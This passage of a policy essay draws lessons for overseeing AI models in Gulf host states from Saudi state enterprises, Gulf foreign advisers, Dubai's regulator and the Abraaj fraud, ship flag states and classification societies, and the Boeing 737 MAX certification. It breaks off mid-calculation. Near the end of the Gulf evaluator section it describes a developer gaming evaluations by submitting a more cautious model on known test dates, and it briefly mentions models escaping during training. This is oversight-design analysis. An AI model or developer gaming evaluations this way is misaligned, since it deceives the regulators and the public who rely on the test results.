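citizens on the public payroll, against 1.7 million Saudis in private jobs in early 2020. A ministry that exists partly to share out wealth can't easily turn away applicants who lack skills or dismiss employees who do little.

Rulers sometimes exempt one organisation from this system. Within a few years, Saudi Arabia ran its heavy industry both with and without such an exemption. *Petromin* (Hertog, 2008) follows the state agency of that name, which the government created in 1962 to develop oil, minerals and industry. Petromin had no capital of its own. Its governor, Abdulhadi Taher, made most decisions himself, and many of the people he hired seemed underqualified. By 1970 it had more than 3,000 employees. It announced refineries, steel mills and petrochemical plants, but most of these plans failed, and the country's output of refined products rose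 only from 226,000 barrels a day in 1970 to 349,000 in 1984.

In 1975 Crown Prince Fahd took petrochemicals away from Petromin and gave them to a new ministry under Ghazi al-Gosaibi, a young man he had chosen. A year later the ministry founded SABIC with $2.8 billion in capital and few managers. Its founders wanted it to be a counterexample to Petromin, and they abandoned or renegotiated every project they inherited. SABIC became one of the world's largest chemical companies.

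Aramco was already well run when the Saudi state bought out its American owners during the 1970s. The state kept the American management structure and gradually promoted Saudis the company had trained. Ali Naimi joined Aramco at age 11, studied in the United States on a company scholarship, and became its president in 1983.

In extracts that Jadaliyya published from his 2011 book, Hertog attributes such successes to technocrats whom the royal family handpicked. They could recruit and reward staff under separate rules, and some had permission to bypass the rest of the bureaucracy. They also needed protection, since a manager who refuses to hire a prince's client needs the support of someone more powerful than the prince. In a 2010 article in *World Politics*, Hertog also used two political conditions to explain why several Gulf monarchies have profitable state companies and many other developing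 countries do not. The rulers could make economic policy without much bargaining, and they had never mobilised the masses with populist promises, which elsewhere turned state companies into a source of jobs for supporters.

A patron isn't enough to protect an agency. Petromin also had patrons in King Faisal and his oil minister, Ahmad Zaki Yamani, but a nephew killed the king in March 1975, and Fahd, who distrusted Yamani, then scaled the agency back. Yamani lost his job in 1986, and Taher lost his two months later. Petromin probably deserved this, but a good organisation could have lost its protector in the same way.

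Two features of the successful companies would be hard to reproduce in a body that tests AI models. SABIC and Aramco sell to customers who can buy elsewhere, so a ruler can judge their managers from the accounts. But a bad evaluator might go unnoticed until a model it had passed caused harm. The companies also bring in revenue, while an evaluator needs funding and sometimes tells the ruler to delay a project.

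Enclaves also don't seem to improve the agencies around them much. In 2003, after three years of high oil revenues, Hertog visited the telex room of a Saudi ministry and found that ministries still sent each other messages using amber monitors from the 1970s. He found that reforms usually worked if one capable body could carry them out alone, as with the privatisation of Saudi Telecom, and often failed if they needed several agencies or the lower ranks of the bureaucracy. One body can test a model, but acting on the result could involve the energy ministry, the telecoms regulator, the state investment fund and whichever ministries already use the model.

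### What happens to advisers who stay

An expert enclave in a new field has to be staffed by foreigners at first, and the Gulf has long experience of hiring them. Some Saudis call their planning ministry the "Ministry of McKinsey". The consulting market in the six Gulf monarchies, which includes work for private clients, exceeded $2.7 billion in 2015, about thirty times the current annual budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. By 2017 it had passed $2.8 billion, almost half of it in Saudi Arabia, according to Democracy Digest's *Weaponizing advice*.

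In *Adviser to the King*, Calvert Jones (2019) asked whether such experts make decisions more rational and whether they win public support for reforms. She spent 19 months in the region between 2009 and 2017, based mostly in the UAE but working in all six monarchies. She interviewed more than 65 experts and watched advisers and rulers together at palace events. Much of her evidence concerns school reform, and some comes from urban planning, infrastructure and economic policy.

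She found that new advisers were often frank. Tony Blair's consultancy wrote what one interviewee called a "scathing report" for the emir of Kuwait, and an early McKinsey study of Bahrain's schools revealed embarrassing facts. Experts also collected data that rulers had never seen in an organised form. They tended to become less frank when they had to compare courses of action, and especially if they stayed on to carry out their own recommendations. They said less, mentioned a problem once and then dropped it, or softened it in a cheerful presentation. They rarely lied outright, though one former consultant to Abu Dhabi's Executive Council admitted to having "made up some performance indicators".

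Jones traces the change to the advisers' insecurity. A ruler can dismiss them without giving a reason, and a foreigner who loses a job may have to leave the country. One curriculum expert in the UAE learned that somebody had asked for her visa to be revoked "in the public interest". Rivals were always waiting to take over a contract, and rulers blamed advisers for failures. A RAND adviser in Qatar said the emir had chosen among options presented by the adviser's team, but that everyone called the school reforms RAND's when they ran into trouble.

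As a result, senior leaders became overconfident. An adviser in the UAE drew up a plan to reform all the country's schools in seven years. The education minister cut it to five, and the next day the prime minister cut it to three. The adviser had private doubts but went along with this. When another expert warned officials that no country had reformed its schools without a long commitment, they answered, "Excellent! Then we will be the first." When a reform disappointed them, rulers usually blamed the particular advisers and hired new ones, who often started over without records of the previous attempt.

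Jones ran three experiments in which students at two universities in Kuwait City read a mock newspaper article about a planned reform and gave their opinions. Students were less supportive of education and infrastructure reforms if the article mentioned top international experts, and using local experts did not reliably raise support. This evidence is narrower than the interviews because the students were judging imaginary reforms in one country. But it suggests that a government would get little public credit for a safety verdict from foreign evaluators, particularly if the verdict meant losing a service people liked.

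The interviews can't show how much worse Gulf advisers are than advisers in democracies, who also want their contracts renewed, because Jones did not study a comparison group there. But experts normally have a reason to exaggerate how much good they do, so it is more credible when so many describe their own silence. Jones also found that experts who worked on narrower, more technical tasks seemed to do better than those who advised rulers directly. This matters for AI because someone who measures how often a model gives usable instructions for a nerve agent may report the number honestly for years. The pressure would come when a minister asked whether the number was low enough to open the data centre on time.

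Her findings conflict with the advice drawn from absorptive capacity theory, which is to favour foreign specialists who stay for years and teach their colleagues. Advisers who stay longer know more about the organisation but have more to lose by speaking up. Replacing them often would keep them frank, but each new adviser would have to start again. It seems better to keep them and protect them when they speak up, for example with contracts that only an outside panel can end early and visas that don't depend on the ministry they advise.

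### Courts and regulators from abroad

The UAE has gone further than hiring advisers. In 2004 it changed its constitution to allow *financial free zones*, districts exempt from federal civil and commercial law but not from federal criminal law. The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) opened that year, and Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM) followed in 2015. Each zone makes its own commercial laws in English and has its own courts, with many judges from England and other common-law countries. ADGM applies English common law directly. Its first chief justice, Lord Hope, had been deputy president of the UK Supreme Court.

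The zones' financial regulators recruited in the same way. The Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA) licenses and inspects firms in the DIFC and can fine them, and firms can appeal to an independent tribunal. Its chief executive was an American, Bryan Stirewalt, in 2019 and an Australian, Ian Johnston, in 2023. Dubai wanted foreign banks, which wanted rules and judges they recognised, so the ruler had a commercial reason to let the foreign regulators and judges do their jobs properly.

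In mid-2004, before the DIFC opened, Dubai dismissed Phillip Thorpe, the former British regulator it had hired to run the DFSA, and Ian Hay Davison, who chaired its regulatory council. Both had been in a dispute with the zone's management over the regulator's independence. The zone then opened under a law that made the DFSA a separate body, and the DFSA has since built a good reputation. But the DIFC's president, a member of Dubai's ruling family, still appoints the DFSA's board.

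### How Dubai's regulator missed Abraaj

The DFSA's hardest test was Abraaj, the largest private equity firm in the Middle East, which managed about $14 billion. The DFSA licensed only one of the group's more than 300 companies, Abraaj Capital. The DFSA's *Decision Notice* (2019) explains how that company deceived the regulator for over a decade.

Abraaj Capital had to hold capital of at least a quarter of its annual expenditure or $500,000, whichever was higher, at all times. From the end of 2012 it had to hold this in cash or similar assets. It reported its position to the DFSA every quarter. On 29 December 2015 it had $184,852 in the bank and needed about $2.7 million. Its parent company sent it $8 million the next day, in time for the quarterly report, and took the money back on 3 January. The parent did much the same in most quarters. In two quarters no money was moved, and Abraaj Capital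 had less than $10,000 in the bank on the reporting date but still reported that it had enough capital.

The money was there for about four days in a quarter of roughly 91. If the DFSA had asked for a bank statement on one random day in such a quarter, it would have caught the firm with a probability of

1 − 4 / 91 ≈ 96%.

Meanwhile the parent, Abraaj Investment Management, ran most of the group's funds from the same offices without a licence. Its registered address was in the Cayman Islands, where it had no staff. According to the DFSA's *Decision Notice* (2019) on the parent, the company also used investors' money to pay its own running costs and to cover shortfalls in other funds.

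Outsiders found the problem first. The Economist's *Abraaj, a private-equity firm, files for provisional liquidation* reports that Abraaj had asked investors in a health-care fund for $545 million and left nearly $280 million of it unspent for an unusually long time. Abraaj blamed delays in building hospitals. Four dissatisfied investors hired a forensic auditor. Gulf Business' *Dubai's Abraaj denies wrongdoing related to $1bn healthcare fund* names them as the Gates Foundation, the World Bank's private-sector arm, and the British and French development finance bodies CDC and Proparco. The table combines these accounts with the emails described in The National's *Abraaj whistleblower emails warned investors ahead of scandal and collapse of firm*.

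| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March–April 2007 | Abraaj begins moving money around reporting dates and managing funds without a licence |
| 2009 | Abraaj's compliance staff warn managers about the unlicensed business; in September the DFSA makes its first on-site risk assessment |
| September 2017 | Anonymous emails warn investors against Abraaj's new $6 billion fund |
| Late 2017 | The four investors ask where their money is |
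| January 2018 | The DFSA receives an anonymous complaint |
| 2 February 2018 | The Wall Street Journal reports that the investors have hired an auditor |
| 29 March 2018 | The DFSA opens a formal investigation and orders an independent report on Abraaj Capital's finances |
| 18 April 2018 | Abraaj's compliance staff tell the DFSA that the company has too little capital |
| 3 May 2018 | The DFSA bars Abraaj Capital from taking new clients or sending money to the rest of the group |
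| June 2018 | The parent companies enter provisional liquidation |

The DFSA's powers worked well once it used them. In under three weeks, Abraaj's compliance staff discovered the missing capital because they were collecting bank statements for a report the DFSA had ordered. But the DFSA had not asked for the same statements in the previous eleven years, even though it had inspectors, legal powers and experienced foreign managers.

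The DFSA also had a clue from 2015, when Abraaj Capital began telling it that only 8% to 12% of the staff on its visas did regulated work for the company. The rest worked in the same offices, which might have prompted the DFSA to ask what they did there. In the DFSA's defence, Abraaj had set out to deceive it and an auditor had approved the accounts. The DFSA's notices contain no sign that anyone in government told it to leave Abraaj alone, and it seems to have trusted what the firm chose to report.

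In July 2019 the DFSA imposed its largest fines ever. It fined the parent $299.3 million, which combined a fifth of its management fees over almost 11 years with the whole shortfall of about $184 million in two funds. It fined Abraaj Capital $21.8 million, before a 30% discount for settling. Both companies were already in liquidation, so collecting the fines could have left less money for the investors they had cheated. The DFSA promised to consider this before enforcing the fines.

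The DFSA then fined Naqvi $135.6 million and banned him from working in the zone. The appeal tribunal upheld the decision in December 2022, the DFSA (2023) reported. Naqvi has denied the related US fraud charges. In March 2023 he lost a court challenge in London against his extradition, according to The Express Tribune's *Abraaj founder loses appeal against extradition* (2023). The DFSA (2022) also announced fines of $1.5 million for the auditor, KPMG LLP, and $500,000 for one of its partners. The DFSA's *Amended Decision Notice* (2022) on the partner repeats the finding that Abraaj Capital broke the capital rules except for a few days around each reporting date. KPMG and the partner disputed the findings and appealed.

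ADGM's regulator has had a milder version of the same trouble. An enclave can punish inadequate controls against money laundering severely and still find them years late. ADGM took action against a firm whose controls had been inadequate from June 2017 to January 2023.

### How far the zones' standards spread

In March 2022 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, put the UAE on its "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. Dubai's foreign-staffed financial regulator was almost 18 years old by then. Anti-money-laundering law is federal and applies inside the zones, but most of the FATF's concerns were about activity outside them. In its 2020 evaluation, the FATF had criticised the small number of money-laundering prosecutions, especially in Dubai, and warned that criminals could hide behind companies registered in any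 of 39 separate registries. It also wanted better supervision of businesses such as estate agents and gold dealers.

Good regulators in two small districts had evidently not led to good prosecutors or company registries in the rest of the country. There was no particular reason to expect this, since the DFSA's inspectors were responsible for overseeing firms in the DIFC, and a registry in another emirate had little to gain from copying the DFSA's methods.

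The mainland then improved quickly under pressure. Grey-listing makes foreign banks more cautious about a country's business, and the FATF gave the UAE a list of specific things to fix. The government, which had already set up a central office to coordinate the work, increased investigations and fines and gave its financial intelligence unit more resources. The FATF removed the UAE from the list in February 2024. Anti-corruption campaigners thought this was too soon, and the European Union kept the UAE on its own high-risk list until 2025. Even so, with leaders who wanted it to succeed and outsiders checking, a reform that involved dozens of agencies made real progress in two years. That is better than Hertog's Saudi cases would suggest.

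No comparable pressure existed for data protection. The DIFC has had a data protection law since the 2000s and ADGM since 2015. Both zones have working commissioners who can investigate complaints and impose fines, and companies must register with them. Since September 2023 the DIFC has also had rules for AI systems that process personal data. Companies must tell people when such a system is in use, and high-risk uses must meet audit and certification requirements.

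In mid-2026, the mainland's data law still lacked the regulations needed to apply it. A bank inside the DIFC therefore had a data regulator, while a shop across the road effectively did not. Neither zone is known for very large data fines, but mainland officials could still have copied a working system nearby and probably hired some of the people who ran it.

Since 2011, companies anywhere have been able to agree to settle their disputes in the DIFC's courts. Mainland businesses can therefore use the enclave's judges, though this does little to change the mainland courts. An AI enclave could similarly offer its services to ministries.

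### An enclave of AI evaluators

The UAE or Saudi Arabia could probably staff such a body quickly. It would need the freedom to pay market salaries, hire foreigners and reject well-connected candidates. Gulf rulers have granted all of these freedoms to other enclaves.

Finding the right patron would be harder, because the evaluators would need someone powerful enough to protect them from a data centre company that wanted to open on time. Sheikh Tahnoon could protect them from others, but he would have a conflict of interest over G42, his own company, whose project they would be most likely to delay. The office of his brother, the president, would be a somewhat better choice. A law that fixed the terms of senior staff and let them publish their findings without permission would give some protection if the patron lost interest.

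The Abraaj case also suggests how a developer might get past them. A regulator that licensed only OpenAI's local subsidiary would be in the DFSA's position, supervising one small company while people elsewhere made the important decisions. The duties would have to apply to the model and bind the parent company. A developer that knew the test dates in advance could submit a more cautious version than the one customers use, repeating Abraaj's trick with its quarterly bank balance. Evaluators could guard against this by sending questions to the public service on random days, through ordinary accounts, and comparing the answers with those of the submitted version.

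The experts' skill would probably stay in the laboratory where they worked. Having an excellent laboratory in the same city doesn't teach health ministry officials to question an AI supplier. The Cabinet could send ministry staff to work in the laboratory for a year and require ministries to explain in writing why they rejected its advice. The grey list suggests that ministries would take these measures more seriously if foreign inspectors checked them against published requirements, with a penalty for failing, but no international body yet does this for AI.

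## Flag states and the private inspectors who survey their ships

Liberia and the Marshall Islands regulate two of the world's largest merchant fleets without a core group of experts at home. American companies run their ship registers, and shipowners pay private firms to inspect the ships. More than 95% of inspections of their ships in European ports end without a detention, although the theory of absorptive capacity would predict poor oversight.

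### What a flag state has to do

Wherever a ship sails, it is subject to the law of its *flag state*, the state where its owner has registered it. Article 94 of the Convention on the Law of the Sea (United Nations, 1982) requires the flag state to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over the ship in administrative, technical and social matters. The state must also make sure that a qualified surveyor examines the ship before registration and at suitable intervals afterwards, and hold an inquiry after a serious accident on the high seas. If another state has clear grounds to think the flag state is neglecting these duties, it can report the facts to the flag state, which must then investigate.

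The convention also requires a "genuine link" between ship and state, but international law has never defined one, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. *Open registries* therefore accept ships from owners of almost any nationality. The five largest are the Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and Panama. Together with five large Asian and European flags, they cover about 70% of the world's commercial fleet, according to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026).

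Two companies in Virginia run the ship registers of Liberia (LISCR) and the Marshall Islands (International Registries). They enrol ships and collect fees on behalf of the two states. In *The United Nations Convention of the Law of the Sea*, Lloyd (2021), a sea captain, makes the common complaint that registries have spread to countries with little maritime experience, many of which ignore the convention.

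### One survey cycle

The inspectors work for *classification societies*, private bodies that write technical rules for hulls and machinery and check ships against them. A ship that meets a society's rules is "in class". Most flag states also authorise the societies to check on their behalf that ships comply with international safety and pollution treaties.

The US Second Circuit appeals court's ruling in *Reino de España v. American Bureau of Shipping* (2012) describes how the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), one of the leading societies, surveys ships. A surveyor visits every year, makes a more thorough intermediate survey about halfway through a five-year cycle, and carries out a "special survey" every fifth year. In the special survey of an oil tanker, surveyors enter the cargo tanks and the ballast tanks, which hold seawater to keep the ship stable. They look for cracks and rust and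 measure the steel's thickness with ultrasound. The surveyor tells the owner what to repair and, once satisfied, recommends that ABS renew the certificates.

| | Class certificate | Statutory certificate |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The society's own rules | International treaties on safety and pollution |
| Who inspects | The society's surveyor | Usually the same surveyor on the same visit |
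| Who pays | The shipowner | The shipowner |
| Who issues it | The society | The society, in the flag state's name |
| Who can withdraw it | The society | The flag state, and the society if its agreement allows |

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, sets the rules for states that delegate this work. Its *Code for Recognized Organizations (RO Code)* (2013) bars a society from designing, building, owning or maintaining the ships it inspects, and from depending substantially on one company for its revenue. Nearly all of the society's surveyors must be its own employees.

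The state must confirm that the society is capable, ensure it has adequate resources, and specify what it may do, including whether it may cancel certificates. It must also give instructions for dealing with a ship that is unfit to sail. A state with good lawyers and a few knowledgeable officials could manage most of this. Checking the society's work afterwards takes more expertise. In detailed but non-binding advice, the IMO suggests that the state keep staff who know the rules well, inspect some ships itself, and track how often foreign ports detain ships the society has passed. A state may also rely on outside auditors or share the work with other flag states.

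### The Erika

Many inspectors boarded the tanker Erika in its last years, but few entered the tanks that failed. A French commission of enquiry found that the ship, built in Japan in 1975, had sailed under three flags and eight names and had changed classification society three times. Its last owner was a Maltese company controlled by two Liberian companies, and CPEM's *Report of the Enquiry into the Sinking of the Erika* says the commission could not establish with certainty who was behind them.

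The ship last changed classification society in 1998. In February a surveyor from the Italian society RINA found that parts of the deck plating had lost between 18% and 68% of their thickness, and RINA would not accept the ship without major repairs. RINA accepted it that summer, after repairs and a special survey in Montenegro. Malta had delegated the issuing of its statutory certificates to the ship's classification society, so RINA now issued those too.

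RINA last surveyed the ship in Augusta, Sicily, from 22 to 24 November 1999. The steel beams that ran lengthwise under the deck in the two No. 2 ballast tanks had thinned, but nobody measured by how much. RINA asked for measurements to be taken before January 2000, and the ship kept sailing. It broke in two off Brittany on 12 December with almost 31,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil on board. The commission traced the break-up to the weakened structure of the starboard No. 2 tank.

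The other checks on the ship had missed this weakness. Port inspectors in several countries examined the Erika eight times between April 1996 and November 1999 and detained it twice. Oil companies inspected it seven times in its last year or so. None of these inspections covered the structure inside the tanks, which is hard to reach while a tanker is loading or unloading. BP Amoco's inspector, who was on board during the Augusta survey, copied the 1998 thickness measurements from RINA's records. BP Amoco refused to approve the ship until the owner corrected various faults, but ten days later the Spanish company Repsol judged it fit to hire without restriction.

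In May 1999 inspectors in Sardinia checked only the ship's certificates during a port inspection recorded as "extended". They reported no faults, which cancelled the priority that Norway had requested for the ship's next inspection. A service company carried out Malta's own flag-state inspection on the same day, and the shipowner paid for it.

French courts convicted RINA of causing pollution, and France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, upheld the conviction on 25 September 2012. The IOPC Funds (2019), which compensate victims of oil spills, report that the courts also convicted the owner's representative, the president of the company that managed the ship, and the oil company Total, which had chartered it. The Funds also report that the courts awarded the French government, local authorities, associations and individuals €203.8 million, including €165.4 million for material damage.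 According to ITIC's *Erika* (2024), an insurer's summary of the case, court-appointed experts concluded that RINA should have detected the corrosion in 1999, and RINA paid €35.8 million.

### The Prestige

The tanker Prestige flew the flag of the Bahamas, and ABS had classed it since its launch in 1976. Its final special survey took place in Guangzhou, China, in April and May 2001. ABS's Hong Kong office faxed summaries of the results to headquarters in Houston on 23 May. Headquarters renewed the class certificate the next day, before it had the full report on the steel's thickness.

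The Prestige's last annual survey took place in the United Arab Emirates from 15 to 25 May 2002. The surveyor did not inspect the tank where the hull later began to fail. It could carry either oil or ballast water, and ABS's rules treated such tanks less strictly than those used only for ballast. In October 2001, after an accident to another tanker, ABS had concluded that on older ships both types needed careful inspection every year, but had not yet put this into practice. The hull failed on 13 November 2002, and the ship sank six days later, 140 miles off Spain.

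ABS told MarineLink that port inspectors had visited the ship five times since 1998 without detaining it. The Bahamian minister responsible said there was no evidence that the Bahamas had fallen short of any standard, and BFSB's *Highest Standard* (2002) cites ABS's excellent reputation. The minister may well have been right, because a flag state can meet its formal duties by appointing a good classification society, even if it knows very little about a particular ship.

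Spain sued ABS in New York in 2003. A district court ruled in 2010 that ABS owed Spain no duty of care. In 2012 the Second Circuit also ruled against Spain, without deciding whether ABS owed it a duty. Spain had conceded that classification societies should be exempt from liability for ordinary negligence, so it had to show that ABS's senior managers had been reckless, and the court found too little evidence of that. Spain relied partly on a fax in which the ship's captain allegedly warned of serious problems three months before the sinking. The fax was addressed to an ABS subsidiary, and there was no evidence that it had reached ABS itself.

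France sued the classification society ABS in French courts, where ABS claimed the immunity that foreign states enjoy. The Cour de cassation (2019) rejected the claim. According to the CMI Database of maritime rulings, a society can share the flag state's immunity when it issues statutory certificates in the state's name, but not when it classes a ship under a contract with the owner. France was suing over the classification work, so its case could continue. In a later case about a Panamanian ferry on which more than 1,000 people died, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that victims could sue RINA in Italy despite its claim to Panama's immunity, according to Agence Europe's *Italian companies which certified a sinking Panamanian vessel*.

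Neither Malta nor the Bahamas was held liable in these cases. The threat of a lawsuit probably makes classification societies more careful, but the Erika case took almost 13 years, and Spain's claim against ABS failed after nine.

### Why some open registries do well

In 1982, fourteen European countries agreed to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships. The agreement, the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (MoU), now has 27 member countries, including Canada. Their inspectors can order repairs and detain a ship until the owner makes them. The countries can also ban a ship from their ports, which they did 19 times in 2025.

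The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) ranks 69 flags by their three-year records and sorts them into White, Grey and Black lists. The table shows the five largest open registries, Britain for comparison, and the two worst flags. The percentages are calculated from the other columns.

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | Rank and list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahamas | 1,604 | 40 | 2.5% | 15th, White |
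| Malta | 3,637 | 101 | 2.8% | 16th, White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | 21st, White |
| United Kingdom | 696 | 19 | 2.7% | 24th, White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | 29th, White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | 36th, White |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | 68th, Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | 69th, Black |

Getting onto the White List is not especially hard. The lists use a detention rate of 7% as their yardstick, with a margin for luck. A flag with N inspections normally qualifies if it has fewer detentions than

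0.07N − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93).

For Panama this gives about 369, and Panama had 338. But the Paris MoU reports that, across all flags, inspectors detained ships in only 4.18% of inspections in 2025. The Bahamas, Malta and the Marshall Islands are better than that average, Liberia is slightly worse, and Panama is clearly worse. All five are still far ahead of the flags on the Black List.

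The fleets also differ in ways the table doesn't correct for. A registry with many new ships will look better than one with old ships, even if its officials do the same work. Inspectors detain ships for faults they can find in port, so the figures reflect the condition of fire doors, the most common fault in 2025, more than the condition of the inside of ballast tanks.

Port inspections still give registries a good reason to care about safety. A flag's record helps determine how often inspectors visit its ships. They inspect low-risk ships every two or three years and high-risk ones about every six months. Delays cost shipowners money, so a registry with a bad record may lose customers to a better one. Panama spent several years on the Grey List before returning to the White List in July 2026. The Maritime Executive's *Panama Ship Registry Returns to Paris MoU "White List"* reports that Panama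 had removed substandard ships from its register while under pressure from competitors.

The same port inspections put pressure on the societies. The Paris MoU ranked 31 of them in 2025 by the same formula and uses the results when it assesses a ship's risk. Insurers are another check, because an owner whose ship loses its class will usually struggle to insure it. But insurers rely heavily on the societies' certificates, so they can repeat the societies' mistakes. The Erika, for example, had insurance for the ship and for damage to others.

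A flag state doesn't need many experts to benefit from this system. Its officials can see which of its ships foreign inspectors keep detaining and remove them from the register. They can also withdraw authority from a classification society whose ships do badly. The system works much less well for ships that avoid strict ports. Critics had also accused Panama of sheltering "shadow fleet" tankers, which carry oil under sanctions.

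### Which states could inspect AI models

A port state can inspect a foreign ship without asking the flag state. For an AI model, the closest equivalent of a port state is a state where the developer sells it. That state could similarly test a model its residents use without asking the country that hosted the training. The European Union and South Korea already apply their AI laws to models trained abroad.

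The Paris MoU started as a voluntary agreement among a few countries with busy ports, and AI oversight could start the same way. Countries with large markets could agree on common tests, share the results in one database, and suspend sales of any model that failed until the developer fixed it. A host state with few evaluators could then use their findings. For example, if a developer's models kept failing in Europe, the UAE could refuse to rent it more space in Abu Dhabi, even if no Emirati official could repeat the tests.

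A host that delegated testing to private AI evaluators could borrow some terms from shipping. When a ship changes classification society, the IMO's code requires the old society to hand over its records and any overdue recommendations. A similar rule would prevent a developer from escaping a critical evaluator by hiring a new one. The host should also waive any immunity the evaluator might claim by acting on the host's behalf. Shipping's rule against an inspector depending on one customer would be harder to copy, because ABS classes thousands of ships, while an AI evaluator may have only a handful of large developers as customers.

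The comparison with shipping has several weaknesses. A detained ship cannot sail anywhere, but a model that Europe suspended would keep running for customers elsewhere. If the developer had published the weights, people in Europe could also go on using it.

Market states might also put little pressure on the host. Every ship has one flag, and inspectors can treat the ship more strictly because of it, but a customer in Paris cannot easily tell whether a model was trained in Texas or Abu Dhabi. Market states would more naturally rank developers than hosts, so a careless host might lose no business.

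They would also have too few models to rank hosts fairly. Under the Paris formula, a flag with no detentions needs about 50 inspections before its record is clearly better than the 7% yardstick. Britain's AI Security Institute apparently tested fewer than 50 models from all developers combined in its first two years. Port inspectors also have treaties that specify what a fire door must withstand, but AI testers still lack agreed limits of that kind.

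Foreign testers with only the black-box access that customers have would be in much the same position as the inspectors who walked the Erika's deck. But a country with a large market has a better chance than a small host state of making a developer grant deeper access.

Market states also get involved too late to deal with accidents during training. The OpenAI model that reached the internet in September 2026 was a research model that was not for sale, so a European inspector would have had no reason to test it. If a model escapes during training in Abu Dhabi, the governments of the UAE and the United States are best placed to order a halt.

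## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

In American aviation, the manufacturer's own employees do most of the checking, whereas the classification societies that inspect ships are separate companies from the shipowners. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, has far more experience than any AI regulator a host state could set up soon. It still approved the Boeing 737 MAX airliner without understanding a piece of software that contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

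### How Boeing's employees certify for the FAA

A new aircraft design needs a *type certificate*, which confirms that it meets the safety rules. Each aircraft that leaves the factory then needs its own *airworthiness certificate*. American law lets the FAA delegate much of the work needed to issue both. Under its Organization Designation Authorization program, fully in place since 2009, the FAA authorises a unit inside a company to act on its behalf. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, whom Boeing chose, paid and supervised.

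At the start of a project, the FAA and the manufacturer agree on which rules apply and divide the work into plans. The FAA keeps some of these and delegates the rest to the company's unit, where a member examines the analyses and test results and decides whether each part complies. The FAA is supposed to review this work according to its risk before issuing the type certificate. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, explains that the delegation program was meant for well-understood, low-risk designs, so that the FAA's engineers could concentrate on new and safety-critical ones.

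Delegation saves the government money because the manufacturer pays the salaries. It also saves time and gives the FAA access to specialists who know the aircraft and would be hard to hire. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

Before this program, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who worked for manufacturers or as consultants and dealt directly with an FAA contact. One later said that they knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would. Under the new program, the engineers dealt with the FAA through Boeing managers, partly so that fewer questions would reach the FAA's experts. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the unit members who replied perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Two senior managers of the 737 MAX program told the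 committee that they did not consider undue pressure a significant problem.

After the crashes, the FAA asked a panel from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, including the UAE's, to review the certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) counted 45 people in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing. Only 24 were engineers, about one for every 62 members of Boeing's unit. These engineers, some possibly new to the work, covered five aircraft families. The UAE's young nuclear regulator had slightly more people than that to review a single reactor design.

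### How MCAS passed certification

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and placed them differently, which affected how the aircraft handled. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with earlier versions. Consistent handling was commercially important because Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without full flight simulator training.

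MCAS used one of two sensors that measure the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle seemed too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight tests, the aircraft also behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to those conditions. The original version could move the stabiliser 0.6 degrees at a time, and the final version 2.5 degrees.

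In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. The delegated work included the plans for the flight controls and stabiliser that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The FAA had at first kept the safety documents on MCAS for itself.

The FAA had to judge which parts of the design were new and risky to decide what to delegate, and it relied on Boeing for much of the information. In June 2013 Boeing employees discussing how to describe MCAS feared "greater certification and training impact" if they emphasised that it was a new function. They planned to keep calling it MCAS internally but to present it to outsiders as an addition to the speed trim system, which earlier 737s had. A Boeing engineer authorised to act for the FAA agreed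 to the plan.

The House Committee acknowledges that Boeing gave the FAA information about MCAS, including some that described it as new, and that describing MCAS as an addition to speed trim was technically accurate. The committee could not determine whether Boeing meant to deceive. But the FAA did not examine MCAS closely, and in March 2016 it let Boeing remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual.

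The FAA also missed the extension of MCAS to low speeds. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that Boeing did not submit certification documents on the changes, including the system's much greater power to lower the nose. According to Courthouse News, government staff involved in the flight tests knew about the changes, but the engineers responsible for certification did not. The Department of Transportation's inspector general later concluded that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

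### Three assumptions that nobody checked

Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds if MCAS activated by mistake. At its speed of 0.27 degrees per second, the stabiliser would by then have moved

0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees,

which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure to expect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the figure, while a NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer. One of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". In ten seconds, MCAS could complete its full movement of 2.5 degrees, and it could then activate again.

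Another assumption concerned how often MCAS would fail. The rules required a failure this serious to have a probability below 10^−7, or one in ten million. Boeing multiplied the probability of a system failure by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight range. The system itself therefore only had to achieve

10^−7 / 10^−3 = 10^−4,

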